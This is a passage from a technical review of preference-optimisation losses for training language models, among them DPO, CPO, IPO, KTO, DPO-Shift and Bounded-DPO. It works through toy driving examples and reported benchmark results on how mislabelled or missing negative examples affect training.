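| Mistral-8B | 23.8% | 26.3% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8% | 21.8% | 33.0% |

CPO gained between 4 and 11 points over SFT, while training on the same pairs with DPO made two of the three models worse. Mislabelled pairs can't explain DPO's losses, because a judge model rated only 3.8% of the negatives as mostly or fully correct. The obvious difference between the two methods is CPO's imitation term, but the study has no control that received the same amount of additional imitation without negatives.

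Singh and colleagues also found that pairs worked better when different models wrote the two sides. They suggest that one model's correct and incorrect solutions are too similar in style. But if the two sides differ in style, a policy could separate them by learning to tell GPT-4o from Gemini instead of learning which solutions are correct. The gains in accuracy show that the policy learned more than style, but some of the contrast may be of no use. Nobody measured whether the trained models would have made Gemini's mistakes themselves.

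By contrast, Pan and colleagues found that DPO depends mainly on the preferred responses. Better preferred responses helped even when the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses stayed constant. They argue that the common advice to choose pairs with a large gap works mainly because such pairs tend to have better preferred responses.

Their formula shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a translation can be complete, omit a detail or be garbled. Among the preferred translations, 80% are complete and 20% omit a detail. The reference policy is equally likely to produce a complete translation or one that omits a detail, and $\beta = 1$.

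| Rejected translations | Complete translations from the best policy |
|---|---|
| 98% garbled, 1% complete, 1% with an omission | 80% |
| The same, but with much worse garbling | 80% |
| 80% with an omission, 20% complete | 94% |

Making the garbled translations worse changes nothing, because none of the preferred translations are garbled. Replacing them with translations that have omissions does change the result, because some preferred translations also have omissions. Better preferred translations help in either case. If 90% of them are complete, the figures rise to 90% with garbled negatives and 97% with omissions.

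The kind of negative can therefore matter much more than how bad it is. The percentages are only an illustration, because the formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that the preferred and rejected outputs in a pair are drawn independently, which is often untrue of real pairs.

The usefulness of near-miss negatives also depends on how good the policy is before preference training. The translation model had already learned most of what it could from imitation, and further SFT on the preferred translations changed its scores by half a point or less. Near-miss negatives could still improve it. A policy that is poor at the whole task has more to gain from better examples to copy.

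The studies also used different losses. The evidence that negatives matter comes from CPO, which trains the model to imitate the preferred response at full weight, while Pan and colleagues studied DPO. In both the translation study and the multi-table study, DPO either improved the model far less than CPO did with the same pairs or made it worse.

If the engineer's policy still leaves the track at most bends, she should spend her money on more and better laps. Once it drives cleanly except for a few recurring mistakes, such as braking late for one corner, preference pairs with those mistakes as the rejected examples are probably worth the simulator time.

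## Adding a term that protects good behaviour

Even after an audit, some invalid pairs will probably remain, so a developer may want a loss that limits the damage they do. Training can make the preferred response less probable, as with the policy that learned to steer 4 degrees. It can also suppress a good response that was labelled as rejected, as with the right-hand pass at the fork. Most published remedies address the first harm, and some make the second worse.

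### Imitating the preferred response

The simplest remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

CPO contains this term by design, with a weight of 1.

In the steering example, the logits for 1, 2 and 4 degrees were $t$, $2t$ and $4t$, and the pair had 2 degrees as the preferred action and 1 degree as the rejected one. DPO alone raises $t$ without limit, so the probability of the preferred action falls towards zero. With $\beta = 1$ and an imitation weight of 1, training stops near $t = 0.09$, where the preferred action has a probability of 0.321, only slightly below its initial 0.333.

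A weight of 1.5 would keep $t$ at zero and the preferred action at 0.333. Any higher weight makes $t$ negative, which makes the rejected action more probable than the preferred one. This policy has too few parameters to avoid that trade-off, but a large network usually has more freedom.

The weight that prevents a fall here is 1.5 times $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ it would be 0.15. An imitation weight therefore means little without the value of $\beta$. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, with 0.03. It set the upper limit at 0.5 because that weight made the imitation and comparison losses about equal at the start of training. But equal losses can have very different gradients. With $\beta = 0.1$, an imitation term with a weight of 0.5 initially pushes the preferred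 response ten times as hard as the comparison term does.

The term prevents displacement in practice. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Under plain DPO, the preferred solutions lost probability, especially if the model had already gone through SFT on them. With the imitation term, they gained probability and test accuracy was higher. SFT alone raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the preferred ones, so the preference comparison was still useful. Xu and colleagues found that translation quality fell when they removed either term from CPO, and that adding the imitation term to DPO improved translation quality significantly.

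Cho and colleagues object that the two terms are hard to balance, because the imitation term increasingly dominates as the margin grows. When they plotted the combined loss, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did not correct DPO's weakness, a weight of 1 did, and a weight of 10 favoured policies far from the reference.

They also trained a small Qwen model with a weight of 1, and the probability of the preferred responses rose towards 100%. They trained it for 100 passes over 1% of a dataset, which encourages memorisation, so the result probably exaggerates the effect of a single pass over the full dataset.

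### Why the same term fails at the fork

At the fork, the imitation term rewards only the left-hand pass, so it pushes the policy away from the right-hand pass, just as the comparison does. Giving the imitation term a larger weight only speeds this up.

This may explain why CPO can damage a policy despite including the protective term. This is an inference, but it fits the gridworld and racing study's finding that CPO struggled to recover several distinct ways of doing a task.

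One way to test it would be to apply the imitation term to every good demonstration, and not only to the preferred responses. Suppose half the engineer's clean laps pass on the left and half on the right, but her pairs always prefer the left. Once crashes and stops have become negligible, the share of left-hand passes, $q$, settles where

$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

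With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy goes left 55% of the time and right 45%. With $\beta = 1$, it goes left 75% of the time and right 25%. The bad pairs still bias the policy towards the left, but they no longer eliminate the right-hand route. The engineer needs demonstrations of both routes, but she doesn't need to know which pairs are bad. The behaviour-cloning term that helped GRPO in the racing study may have worked in a similar way.

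*SLIME* (2026) protects rejected responses directly, because they are often fluent and partly correct. Alongside an imitation term, it adds a penalty that grows sharply when their tokens become very improbable. At the fork, this would help keep the right-hand pass from disappearing. But the penalty applies equally to a good pass and a crash, so it also limits how far training can suppress real mistakes.

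### Changing the balance inside the comparison

Three other methods keep DPO's comparison but change how much each response contributes. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the changes in the log-probability of the preferred and rejected responses since the start of training. The losses for one pair are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{DPO-Positive:}\quad & -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_w - h_l - \lambda\max(0,\,-h_w)\,]\big)\\
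\text{Bounded-DPO:}\quad & -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\Big[\,h_w - \log\frac{s\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-s)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big]\Big)\\
\text{DPO-Shift:}\quad & -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_w - f\,h_l\,]\big)
\end{aligned}$$

DPO-Positive, from the *Smaug* paper, adds a penalty when the preferred response's probability falls below its starting value. Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained policy, with weight $s$, and the reference policy. The reference policy's share keeps the mixture above zero. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's change by a number $f$ between 0 and 1, much as the regulariser in Contrastive Preference Learning does.

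Each method increases the weight on the preferred response's gradient, $g_w$, relative to the weight on the rejected response's gradient, $g_l$. Let $k$ be the ratio of the first weight to the second, which is 1 for plain DPO. A small step lowers the preferred response's log-probability only when the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ exceeds $k\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. Razin and colleagues also conclude, for a single pair, that an SFT term or a larger weight on the preferred response helps raise its log-probability.

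In the steering example, the probability of the preferred action does not fall at first only if $k$ is at least 4. The table shows where training stops with $\beta = 1$.

| Method | Ratio $k$ | Final probability of the preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | falls towards 0 |
| DPO with imitation, $\alpha = 1$ | 3 at first, then rising | 0.321 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 2$ | 3 while below the starting level | 0.319 |
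| Bounded-DPO, $s = 0.5$ | 2 at first, then rising | 0.296 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 2 | 0.252 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 1.05 | falls towards 0 |

When $\lambda$ is 3 or more, DPO-Positive leaves the steering policy unchanged, so training neither harms nor improves it.

None of the three methods stops the right-hand pass from losing probability. At the fork, the preferred action only gains probability, so DPO-Positive's penalty never applies and the method is identical to DPO. Bounded-DPO and DPO-Shift reduce the right-hand pass's probability more gently than DPO does.

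### Does Bounded-DPO work better?

Cho and colleagues argue that DPO-Positive corrects too little. It behaves like DPO whenever the preferred response's probability is above its starting level, and it can still reach its minimum loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. In a toy test with four prompts and four responses per prompt, DPO-Positive stopped the preferred responses from losing probability. But on one prompt the preferred response barely gained any, and on some prompts responses outside the pair became more likely.

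Bounded-DPO guarantees that if its loss on a pair never rises during training, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction $1-s$ of its starting probability. This is because the ratio of the preferred probability to the mixture then never drops below its starting value, and the mixture never drops below $1-s$ times the rejected response's starting probability. With $s = 0.5$, the preferred response can lose at most half its probability, which is very little for a response of many tokens. But the proof covers a single pair. When a policy trains on thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the guarantee doesn't apply to those pairs.

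In the Qwen run, Bounded-DPO, DPO-Positive and DPO with imitation made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, while plain DPO made both less likely. Bounded-DPO and DPO-Positive also stayed close to the reference policy. Cho and colleagues tested the methods on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on GSM8K.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
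|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with imitation | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO, $s = 0.5$ | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, and it beat DPO at every value of $s$ tested. However, each score comes from a single run. IFEval has 541 instructions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, which is as large as the gap between Bounded-DPO and DPO. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because all the methods were tested on the same instructions. The consistent order is encouraging, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

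Cho and colleagues criticise the imitation term for pulling the policy away from the reference, but they also prove that the Bounded-DPO loss is lowest when the preferred response has probability 1 and the rejected one has probability 0. A policy at that minimum would also be far from most reference policies. Bounded-DPO stayed close to the reference in their run because training stopped well before the policy reached the minimum.

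### The price of protecting the preferred response

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured what a developer gives up by weakening the rejected side. A DPO-Shift step changes the log-probability of the preferred response, relative to one DPO step, by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$. This amount was positive for 71% of test pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. For the other 29%, weakening the rejected side left the preferred response less probable than DPO would have. Weakening it also reduced the margin for 82% of all test pairs.

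The experiments showed the same trade-off. With smaller values of $f$, the preferred responses became more probable, but the policy ranked fewer pairs correctly. Values slightly above 1 are dangerous because a model trained with $f = 1.05$ soon produced unreadable text.

Raising the probability of the preferred responses didn't always improve the policy. With $f = 0.95$, the preferred test responses had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO, which means the policy gave them a much higher probability. Yet on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores chat answers, the Llama model scored 6.44 with $f = 0.95$ and 6.51 with DPO. The Qwen model scored 6.88 with both methods. Llama did better with $f = 0.9$, at 6.74, but with $f = 0.5$ both models scored well below their DPO-trained versions. Much of the displacement that DPO-Shift prevents therefore seems to have been harmless in general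 chat.

Displacement may also be concentrated in a small part of each response. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant share of it to outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, and its regulariser acts on those tokens.

### What a larger β does

A larger $\beta$ is meant to keep the policy closer to the reference (*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, 2026), but $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that at a fixed learning rate, the policy hardly moves when $\beta$ is very small, drifts furthest at an intermediate value, and drifts less when $\beta$ is large.

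A calculation for the fork shows the same pattern. Suppose the only pair has left as the preferred option and right as the rejected one, and plain gradient descent runs until the learning rate times the number of steps reaches 100.

| $\beta$ | Final margin | Final probability of right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 25% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 nearly eliminates the good right-hand route, although a higher value is supposed to keep the policy closer to the reference. Optimisers that rescale small gradients would change the figures, especially in the first row. Kruzhilov found that runs with almost identical loss curves could differ several-fold in distance from the reference policy, so a developer comparing values of $\beta$ should measure that distance directly.

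In translation, a small $\beta$ raised one quality score but lowered others. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023) reports that with $\beta = 0.1$, BLEURT rose from 60.3 to 64.5, but BLEU fell from 16.4 to 9.9 and the output became repetitive. With $\beta = 0.9$, BLEURT rose only to 61.8, but BLEU also rose, to 17.6. On chat tasks, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that weakening the constraint by lowering $\beta$ generally helped, but only up to a point. A high $\beta$ limits useful changes as well as harmful ones, because it applies equally to valid and invalid pairs.

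### A finite target for the margin

IPO, the loss that Azar and colleagues proposed, gives training a place to stop. It maximises the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy. A probability can't exceed 1, so it can't overwhelm the penalty for drift as DPO's unbounded reward can, a contrast that *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the resulting loss, which for one pair is

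$$\Big(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for drift. The loss rises again if the margin overshoots its target. If a fraction $p$ of judges prefer the first response, the best margin is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.1$, a unanimous preference gives a margin of 5, where DPO's would grow without limit.

This partly protects the right-hand pass. With $\tau = 1$, the target margin is 0.5 and the probability of going right falls only from 45% to 34%, but with $\tau = 0.1$ it falls to 0.7%.

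IPO protects the preferred response less. In the steering example with $\tau = 1$, training stops at $t = 0.5$, where the probability of the preferred action has fallen to 0.23. Razin and colleagues saw similar falls with IPO and DPO in their one-word tests. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* notes that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two responses.

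A cautious target can also leave mistakes in place. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO adds its target margin to the reference policy's log-ratio. If the reference policy makes a mistake ten times as often as it gives the right answer, perfect training with $\tau = 1$ still leaves the mistake about six times as likely as the right answer. The setting that protects the fork is therefore too weak to correct a mistake that the reference policy strongly favours.

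### Making imitation a constraint

Jian and colleagues treat imitation as a condition that preference training has to satisfy. They divide the model into its main weights, $\phi$, and a small set of added weights, $\theta$, called an adapter. The main weights should imitate good examples as well as they can, given the adapter, while the whole model learns from the pairs. In practice, they minimise

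$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}\big) + \gamma\,\max\big(0,\ \lVert g_l\rVert - \lVert g_w\rVert\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}$ is the lowest imitation loss the main weights could reach with the current adapter. The algorithm estimates this loss by running a few extra SFT steps. For the main weights, the middle term has the same gradient as an ordinary imitation term.

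The last term penalises pairs in which the rejected response has the larger gradient. When the preferred response's gradient is at least as long, the overlap can't exceed $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, so a small DPO step can't lower the preferred response. (The paper describes this term as a guard against gains by the rejected response, but that would need the opposite inequality.)

On GSM8K, this method reached 49.3% with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 44.3% for SFT and 35.4% for SFT followed by DPO. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 54.4%, 50.5% and 49.6%. The Qwen model had scored 36.3% before SFT, so plain DPO erased its entire gain from SFT, while the Llama model lost only about 1 point. No run used a simple imitation term, so the comparison doesn't show how much the two-level design adds. The imitation examples can come from a separate dataset, so the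 engineer could include right-hand passes in it even if her pairs reject them.

### What the reference policy fails to protect

DPO's own safeguard is the reference policy, but it can also preserve the reference policy's mistakes. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), Yang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind DPO-Shift, compare DPO with the best policy under classic RLHF. Let $\delta$ be a policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one. The best RLHF policy has

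$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, $\delta^*$ is negative, and even the best RLHF policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. That policy is the optimal compromise between reward and drift under the RLHF objective, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens. But the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so training can stall while the rejected response is still more probable.

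The equivalence assumes that $\delta^*$ is positive for every pair. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback, with $\beta = 0.1$, 45.5% of pairs violated this assumption. The reference policy's $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward correction averaged only 0.20. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so much of that spread may come from differences in length and wording. If $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ were unrelated to quality, nearly half of all pairs would violate the assumption anyway.

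The reward scale matters too. A correction of 0.20 means an average reward gap of 0.02. With a gap that small, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that judges would choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time. Either most of the pairs are nearly ties, or the reward model's scores are on a different scale from the one the formula requires.

Their remedy keeps the reference policy but subtracts an extra amount inside the sigmoid, so that DPO keeps increasing the margin until it is larger than it would otherwise be. This amount is $\gamma$ times the sum of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the two responses. For a long response, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is extremely large, so a working version presumably rescales the probabilities, for example by averaging over tokens.

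To test the extra margin, researchers deliberately damaged the reference policy by training it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the remaining pairs for preference training. On AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for answer length, DPO won 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% of comparisons respectively, while the method with the extra margin won 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. With the ordinary reference policy the gap was much smaller, at 26.6% for the method with the margin and 25.1% for DPO.

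The extra margin helps when the rejected responses are real mistakes that the reference policy favours. It would do harm at the fork, because the training would push strongly against the right-hand pass for longer. A developer should be confident that the labels are correct before using it.

### Choosing and tuning a remedy

The signs in this table follow from the losses and experiments above, but no study has tested them as a set of diagnostics. "Preferred falls" means the preferred response becomes less probable, and "good alternative suppressed" means a good response in the rejected slot becomes less probable.

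| Remedy | Harm addressed | Setting to tune | Sign that it is too weak | Sign that it is too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of preferred responses | Preferred falls | $\alpha$, relative to $\beta$ | Preferred responses keep losing probability | The policy memorises the preferred responses |
| Imitation of all good demonstrations | Both | $\alpha$ and the mix of demonstrations | Good routes disappear | Known mistakes are as common as after SFT |
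| DPO-Positive | Preferred falls | $\lambda$ | Preferred responses settle below their starting level | The policy hardly changes |
| Bounded-DPO | Preferred falls | $s$ | Both responses fall, as under DPO ($s$ near 1) | Rejected responses hardly fall ($s$ near 0) |
| DPO-Shift | Preferred falls | $f$ | Preferred responses keep losing probability ($f$ near 1) | The policy ranks many more pairs wrongly ($f$ too low) |
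| Larger $\beta$ | Both, by limiting all change | $\beta$, together with the learning rate | The policy drifts far from the reference or repeats itself | Task results stay at their starting level |
| IPO | Mainly good alternative suppressed | $\tau$ | Good routes become very rare | Mistakes the policy favoured at the start remain common |
| Two-level training | Preferred falls | $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ | Accuracy drops below SFT | Results are no better than SFT |
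| Extra margin from the reference policy | Reference policy favours a real mistake | $\gamma$ | The mistake stays more probable than the right answer | Good alternatives disappear |

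## Training when no valid negatives can be found

An engineer who can't find valid negatives can still train the policy without preference pairs. Her options depend on whether she has only good examples, actions individually labelled good or bad, or an environment that can score new attempts.

### Good examples only

When the data contains only clean laps, SFT is the safest method because it doesn't require inventing a rejected action. If the driver passed an obstacle on the left in 120 laps and on the right in 80, the SFT loss is lowest when the policy goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, so the policy keeps both routes.

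The policy must be able to represent two separate choices. A language model can do this because it gives every possible token its own probability, but a controller that outputs a single steering angle and trains on squared error can't. If half the training laps steer 10 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 10 degrees right, the controller minimizes its loss by steering at 0 degrees, which sends the car into the obstacle.

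SFT can't teach the policy which of its likely mistakes are dangerous. For example, training on a driver's clean laps lowers the probability of crashes and of good racing lines the driver never took, without distinguishing between them. The clean laps also don't show what to do after braking too late.

If the engineer can run the policy and recognise a success, she can add the policy's own successful attempts to the training data. In the fork example, she discards the crashes and stops, and half the remaining attempts go left and half go right. SFT on these attempts makes both failures rarer without rejecting either route. Collecting ten successes takes about 11 attempts if the policy succeeds 90% of the time, but 200 if it succeeds 5% of the time.

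Repeated filtering can still gradually eliminate a route. If left-hand passes succeed 95% of the time and right-hand passes 80%, each round multiplies the ratio of left to right by about 1.19, and ten rounds multiply it by about 5.6. Filtering also keeps every action in a successful attempt, including late braking followed by a lucky recovery.

### Separate labels for good and bad actions

Suppose a test driver supervises the policy on a real track and presses a button whenever it does something dangerous. Each press marks a bad action, but nobody records what the policy should have done. DPO can't use these labels because it needs a preferred action to pair with each bad one.

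Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a loss for labels of this kind. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Each example is one response marked desirable or undesirable. With $h_\theta(x,y)$ again standing for the change in the response's log-probability since training began, the loss is

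$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y) - z_0\,]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,z_0 - h_\theta(x,y)\,]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the importance of desirable and undesirable examples, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight applies to a given example. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy. A desirable response lowers the loss only to the extent that its log-probability rises relative to $z_0$. Sampling from the policy to measure $z_0$ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, and they don't backpropagate through the estimate.

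KTO weights each response in proportion to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid in that response's row. The weight is largest at the reference point and shrinks in both directions. With $\beta = 0.1$, a desirable response whose log-probability has fallen 40 below the reference point keeps 7% of its initial weight. By contrast, a DPO pair with a margin of −40 has nearly twice its initial weight. KTO therefore learns little from examples that conflict strongly with the rest of the data. This helps if the label is wrong, but the policy may also fail to learn difficult examples that are correctly labeled.

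The downward push weakens too late to protect a good action that someone has marked undesirable. If the right-hand pass's log-probability has fallen by 4 while the reference point is still near zero, the pass is 55 times less likely, but the push still has 96% of its initial strength. Splitting a bad preference pair into two KTO examples doesn't fix this either, because the rejected response keeps its false label.

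KTO can train on data that is far less balanced than the pairs DPO requires. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples when training Llama-7B and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate, and KTO still outperformed DPO. In another, they kept only one response per prompt from UltraFeedback, which halved the data and removed every pair. KTO trained on this data scored 50.0% on GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for DPO on the pairs and 53.5% for KTO on all the responses.

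The engineer has the reverse imbalance, with many good examples and few bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. For 3,000 good actions and 150 button presses, with $\lambda_D = 1$, $\lambda_U$ should be between about 13 and 20. Weights that large make every mistaken press more harmful. With no button presses at all, KTO reduces to a form of imitation whose training signal weakens as training proceeds, and the engineer might as well use SFT.

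### Learning from bad examples alone

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, give a method that also works without pairs and can even learn from rejected examples alone. It maximises

$$\mathcal{J} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_a}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \kappa\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big),$$

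where $\mathcal{D}_a$ holds the accepted examples and $\mathcal{D}_r$ the rejected ones. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, and $\kappa$ (which the paper writes as $\beta$) sets the strength of the tie to the reference policy.

With accepted examples only, $\alpha = 1$ and the first term is SFT, which needs no tie. Rejected examples do need one, and the reason comes from filtered imitation. Let $b(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ is bad. Imitating the reference policy's good responses means maximising

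$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(1 - b(y))\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[b(y)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The last term lowers the probability of the bad responses. The term before it is $-\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ plus a constant, and it is the only term that preserves the rest of the reference policy's behavior.

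Suppose the engineer rejects only crashes at the fork, and the policy has an independent logit for each action. With no tie to the reference policy, the squeezing effect favours whichever route is already more probable. If left starts at 46% and right at 44%, left's lead grows until the policy never goes right, although the engineer never rejected that route. The same happens for any $\kappa$ below 1. For left and right starting out equal, the table shows the probabilities after training until they settle.

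| | Left | Right | Stop | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 45.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| $\kappa = 2$ | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\kappa = 10$ | 48.1% | 48.1% | 3.7% | 0% |
| $\kappa = 20$ | 47.4% | 47.4% | 5.3% | 0% |

At $\kappa = 2$ the policy also loses the option of stopping, even though no example rejected it, and it would lose a good but rare route in the same way. Only $\kappa = 20$ removes the crash and leaves the other actions in their original proportions. In the derivation, this value is one divided by the share of the reference policy's responses that are bad, here 5%, so the tie has to be stronger when bad responses are rarer.

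Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid run. In each state, the reference policy proposed four actions, and a learned value function, which predicts future reward, marked the best two as accepted and the worst two as rejected. They trained the policy on accepted actions alone, on rejected actions alone, and on both. Training on rejected actions alone needed $\kappa$ above 1 and could collapse quickly without the KL term. Training on accepted actions alone worked at every setting, and training on both needed $\kappa$ above 0.5 for the best results.

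The rejected actions in these tests were plausible because the policy proposed them, but they were only the worse two of four, and both might have been good. The value function was also available throughout and the reference policy was updated during training, so a mistaken rejection could be corrected later, which isn't possible with a fixed set of labels.

A robot-stacking experiment was closer to the engineer's situation, because each state had only one action, labelled either accepted or rejected. A value function was trained on all 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad, and then used to label the actions in the first 40,000.

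| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitation and accepted actions | 26 |
| Imitation and rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Rejected actions helped so much because they counteracted the bad behaviour that the policy had learned by imitation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the dataset to make this effect strong. The engineer's laps are clean, so her policy would have much less bad behaviour to counteract. The result is therefore better evidence for labelling failures in a mixed archive than for inventing failures when the archive is clean.

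### DPO and KTO on the same programs

A coding experiment gives a fairer comparison of paired and unpaired training, because both methods used the same pool of programs. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, sampled eight programs per problem from the model they were about to train and ran each against the problem's tests. For each problem, they kept at most one program that passed and one that failed. DPO could use only the problems that had both, while KTO could use every program they kept.

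For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 5,018 problems yielded 6,573 programs. If every problem yielded at least one program, only 1,555 yielded both a positive and a negative example, so DPO had to leave out more than half of the programs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the two hardest benchmarks.

| Model | BigCodeBench Hard, DPO | BigCodeBench Hard, KTO | LiveCodeBench, DPO | LiveCodeBench, KTO |
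|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 11.5 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

BigCodeBench Hard has 148 problems, so a 0.7-point gap is one problem. KTO's practical advantage here is that it can use unpaired programs, but these added little. All the negatives had failed a test, so the comparison can't show which method works better with invalid ones.

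The other conditions for a valid negative still matter when training without pairs. DeepSeek-Coder's LiveCodeBench score fell from 12.7% to 11.2% when Nechnech and colleagues trained it with KTO on programs written by a Qwen model. The score fell further, from 12.7% to 4.9%, when they set the weight on failed programs ($\lambda_U$) to 2.5 in a variant of KTO that also labels each function in a program. This suggests that a weight of 13 would also be risky.

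Labelling individual functions worked better, because a failed program may contain several correct ones. With unit tests for each function, this variant beat ordinary KTO by about 1.5 points on both hard benchmarks, averaged over three runs. But when GPT-5.4 mini replaced the unit tests as the source of labels, it accepted only 52% of the functions that passed the tests, and the model trained on its labels did worse than ordinary KTO on BigCodeBench Hard. A failed lap can also contain well-driven bends, so the equivalent for the driving policy is to label each bend separately, provided that the labels come from simulator runs or a reliable judge.

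### A few valid pairs and many other examples

Sometimes a developer has a few hundred trustworthy pairs and thousands of single responses with no labels. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, use the pairs to label the rest. Their method, SSPO, scores each response by its average log-probability per token under the policy being trained. It then finds the threshold that separates the preferred responses in the pairs from the rejected ones with the fewest errors, and labels the single responses above it as good and those below it as bad. Training starts with all the weight on the pairs and gradually shifts it to the newly labelled responses.

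A Mistral 7B model trained with SSPO on 611 pairs from UltraFeedback and 20,786 unlabelled answers won 26.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after correction for length. With DPO, the model won 17.0% using the same pairs and 18.0% using ten times as many. SSPO's advantage was not consistent. With 611 pairs, a Llama-3 8B model won 14.8% with SSPO and 14.4% with KTO. SSPO used thousands of answers that DPO did not use at this stage, and the extra training to imitate those answers may explain part of its lead.

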